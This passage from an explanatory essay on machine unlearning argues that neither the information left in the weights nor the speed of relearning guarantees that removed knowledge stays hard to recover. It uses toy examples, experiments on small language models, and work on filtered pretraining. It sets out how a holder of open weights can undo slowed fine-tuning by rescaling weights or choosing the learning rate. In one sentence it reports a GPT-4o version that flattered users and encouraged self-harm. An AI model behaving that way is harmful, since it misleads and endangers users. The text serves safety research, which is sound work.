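Here $\theta_t$ are the weights after $t$ steps from $\theta$, and $A$ is the whole training procedure, including the optimizer, the step size and the choice of which weights to train. The average is over any randomness in $A$. Mutual information describes only the finished model, but recovery time also depends on how someone trains that model afterwards.

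A guarantee based on information alone would be a number $B(I)$ such that every model with remaining information $I$ takes at least $B(I)$ steps to recover.

### One function, many sets of weights

Different weights can compute the same function. Suppose a model's output on a forgotten question is the product $ua$, the correct output is 1, and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(ua - 1)^2$. Unlearning has set $u$ to 0. Multiplying $a$ by any positive number and dividing $u$ by the same number leaves the output at 0. If someone then trains only $u$, with a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies the remaining error by $1 - 0.1a^2$.

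| $a$ | $u$ | Output before fine-tuning | Steps until the loss is at most 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 2,302 |

All three versions contain the same information, because anyone who has one version can compute the others using the scaling factor, which doesn't depend on the forgotten data. But the gradient for $u$ and the effect of a change in $u$ on the output are both proportional to $a$, so tripling $a$ makes learning nine times as fast.

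Rosati and colleagues give the general rule for any invertible linear rewriting $\theta' = M\theta$ that preserves the loss. Gradient descent on the new weights is equivalent to this update of the old ones:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, M^{-1}M^{-\top}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)$$

The matrix in front of the gradient speeds up movement in some directions and slows it down in others. A guarantee that depends only on information has to give every version the same number, so it cannot exceed the recovery time of the fastest one:

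$$B(I) \le \inf_{g}\, \tau^{\epsilon}(T_g(\theta); A)$$

where $T_g(\theta)$ ranges over the possible rewritings. In the table, the limit is one step, even for the model that would take 2,302.

Rosati and colleagues also built an example of this on Pythia-160M, a small language model. They kept the model fixed and attached a classifier for news topics. They set one of the classifier's weight matrices to zero, so that its representation contained no information about the topic. They then varied the scale of the layer before that matrix, which plays the role of $a$. The outputs were identical at every scale. With a fixed learning rate, recovery took a median of 1 step at full scale and 306 steps at one fiftieth of it. At still smaller scales, the classifier did not recover within 500 steps.

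The slow versions offer little protection, because anyone who can choose the learning rate can compensate for the scale. In the table, a step size of 90 makes the model with $a = 0.1$ recover in one step. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* similarly concludes that a change that preserves a model's outputs can slow fine-tuning without removing anything, but that someone who knows enough about the model can restore fast training by making the model larger.

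### When training saw the example

Recovery time can also vary when the information stays the same and nobody rewrites the weights. In another example from Rosati and colleagues, the model is a single number $\theta$, which is also its output. It starts at 0 and trains on a sequence of examples with the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - y)^2$. One example has the sensitive label $Y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the rest have the label 0.

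With a step size of 0.5, the sensitive example moves $\theta$ from 0 to $0.5Y$, and each later example halves it. Suppose training runs for 10 steps, and someone then fine-tunes the result on the sensitive example with a step size of 0.1 until the loss is at most 0.01.

| Position of the sensitive example | Final $\theta$ | Information about $Y$ | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th (last) | $0.5\,Y$ | 1 bit | 12 steps |
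| 9th | $0.25\,Y$ | 1 bit | 16 steps |
| 8th | $0.125\,Y$ | 1 bit | 18 steps |
| 1st | $0.001\,Y$ | 1 bit | 19 steps |
| Never seen | 0 | 0 bits | 19 steps |

In the first four rows, the sign of $\theta$ fully reveals the label. Yet the model that saw the example first takes as long to recover as the one that never saw it. The difference between 12 and 19 steps comes entirely from the starting loss, because fine-tuning shrinks the error by the same factor at every step.

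The example assumes exact arithmetic. On a real computer, enough halvings would round $\theta$ to zero and destroy the label. Rosati and colleagues also moved a block of training text to different positions in the training of Pythia-160M, once with news classification and once with text generation. Recovery tended to be faster when the block came later. They didn't measure how much information remained, so this experiment supports the claim that order affects recovery, but not the claim that the remaining information was equal.

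### No information and one-step recovery

Even removing all the information does not make every version of a model slow to recover. Rosati and colleagues show this with a model that contains none of the information and recovers in one step. Because the fastest version sets the limit, an information-based guarantee of slow recovery fails even when no information remains.

The input $X$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the correct label $Y$ always equals $X$. The model's representation is $Z = aX$. At release $a = 0$, so $Z$ is 0 for every input and contains no information about the label. Because $X^2 = 1$, the fine-tuning loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(a - 1)^2$ on every example. Its gradient at $a = 0$ is $-1$, so one gradient step of size 1 sets $a$ to 1 and makes every answer correct.

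The weights also contain no information about the sensitive data if training never used that data and left $a$ at its starting value. The model can still be useful for something else if it has a separate parameter trained on permitted data.

The released model can recover quickly despite retaining little information because the fine-tuning data supplies the labels. The model contains no information about how inputs relate to labels, but it has an input feature that makes the relation easy to learn. One labelled example is enough to set the only missing number.

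Removing the information doesn't determine how easy it is to relearn. If the representation is $Z = abX$, then $(a, b) = (0, 1)$ and $(0, 0)$ both give zero for every input. Gradient descent can reach the correct answer from $(0, 1)$ in one step of size 1. Plain gradient descent never moves from $(0, 0)$ because both gradients are zero there, although a little random noise would let it start.

### What relearning shows about storage

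Relearning speed is therefore weak evidence of whether a model still stores something. Deeb and Roger had already objected that relearning time lacks a reliable baseline and that some methods are designed to slow fine-tuning.

Rosati and colleagues trained BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to tell world news from business news. They then tried to remove this ability by pushing the hidden representations of those articles toward representations of other articles. The resulting model took an average of 252 steps to recover the ability, while a copy of the pretrained model that had never had this training took 75 to learn it. If relearning speed measured how much information a model stores about a task, the untrained copy would have to store more than the model that had learned the task.

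The comparison isn't perfectly matched because the untrained copy was also much worse at the categories the other model had kept. In a separate run, however, Rosati and colleagues rewrote the weights of the model after removal without changing its outputs or hidden representations, and recovery fell from 280 steps to 25.

A retrained baseline helps, but relearning more slowly than the baseline doesn't prove better erasure. *UNO* (2025), a paper on image generators, reports that after the same short relearning run, all the unlearned models produced less of the forgotten class than the retrained model on handwritten digits, but more of it on celebrity faces. The Korean and arithmetic results of Lee and colleagues remain useful because both students relearned under the same conditions and ranked in the same order at every learning rate. Even there, the gap could partly reflect differences in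 how easily the two networks learn.

The same problem affects models trained on filtered data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological weapons resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text. Rosati and colleagues found that the filtered model's advantage over an unfiltered one could disappear or reverse without any change in how either model behaved as released. Their tests used far less training than the original ones, so they cast more doubt on the claim that missing information explains slow recovery than on the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance*.

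The return of untaught facts is better evidence of storage. If the weights and the facts $T$ used for retraining together contain no information about the tested answers $V$, then

$$I\big(V; A(\theta, T)\big) \le I(V; \theta, T) = 0$$

because training cannot create information about $V$ that was in neither of its inputs. No choice of optimizer, learning rate or rewriting can get around this. Rosati and colleagues' one-step example doesn't conflict with it, because there the fine-tuning data reveals the very relation that the test measures.

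The test is only as reliable as the separation between $T$ and $V$. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a language model released before TOFU existed, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. The model's accuracy on other TOFU questions rose significantly, although it could not have known the answers. The researchers attribute the rise to accidental patterns in the benchmark.

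Measured recovery also depends on how answers are scored. Feng and colleagues found that relearned models largely regained their original accuracy on biology questions when scored by the probabilities of the option letters, but not when scored by the probabilities of the answer text, especially after NPO. The untaught-facts test therefore needs a control model that never learned the facts and receives the same retraining. Deeb and Roger had such a control for invented birthdays but not for facts from pretraining, so accidental patterns may account for part of the recovery they measured for the pretraining facts. Untaught facts that don't return may still be in the weights, for example if each fact has a separate suppressor.

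### Which standard fits which use

Deleting personal data means removing its influence on the model, so the natural reference is a model retrained without that data. How fast the model could relearn the data is irrelevant to this standard. In the training-order example, the model that saw the sensitive label first fails the standard, even though it relearns the label no faster than a model that never saw it. A retrained model passes even if it would learn the data in one step.

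*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) describes output tests as useful for measuring what a model leaks to outside users, but recommends also checking whether the model's representations changed as they would have under retraining. That comparison has to allow for random variation between retraining runs. Yang and Yeung retrained their reference models several times and found that the log-probability of an individual fact could shift by about 0.9 between runs. When they applied fixed thresholds for damage and recovery, the retrained model itself passed the full set of tests in only 1 of 45 cases.

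The law may accept less than this standard. CNIL, the French data protection authority, cites a 2024 opinion by European regulators that data protection law often applies to AI models themselves, because they can memorize personal data. But in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights*, CNIL calls for "realistic and proportionate solutions" and allows developers to take excessive cost into account. According to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*, developers can retrain periodically to handle many requests at once, and must use robust output filters or similar measures where retraining would be disproportionate. Such a filter may satisfy a regulator even though it suppresses the data without deleting it.

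A hosted model with private weights needs a different standard, based on what users can extract with the access they have. They cannot inspect or rewrite the weights, so suppression can be enough if exposure is the main risk, as Yoon and colleagues concede. The provider can also add filters, monitor use and correct failures after release. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI, which returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o in 2025 after outside testers found that the newer one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the filtering project, limits the case for suppression to models that people can reach only through interfaces the developer monitors.

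Even in a hosted model, paraphrases, other languages and adversarial prompts often bring back suppressed content, as Yoon and colleagues point out. If the provider sells fine-tuning, customers can use it to make the model relearn the content, and the provider's own later training might revive it by accident. Someone could also steal the weights. And blocking certain answers leaves broader abilities in place, as in the example of the mathematical solutions used without permission. Suppression is therefore a reasonable choice for a hosted model when an occasional leak would do limited harm and the provider keeps testing, but a poor one when a single leak could be disastrous.

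Once the weights are public, users can switch off external filters, and nobody can recall the copies. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so resistance can only make harmful changes harder. Unlearning should therefore be judged by how much effort recovery takes for a capable person who can choose the optimizer, the learning rate and the form of the weights. We can't determine that effort from low mutual information or from slow relearning under one fixed procedure.

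Removing information from public models is still worthwhile because anyone who wants to restore it must supply it themselves. This protection is strong for a private fact that appears nowhere else, since nobody can fine-tune a model on data they don't have, but weaker for published science. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much training in absolute terms, and expect good data to be harder to obtain. They note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Their filtered models could also use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, and erasure cannot prevent that.
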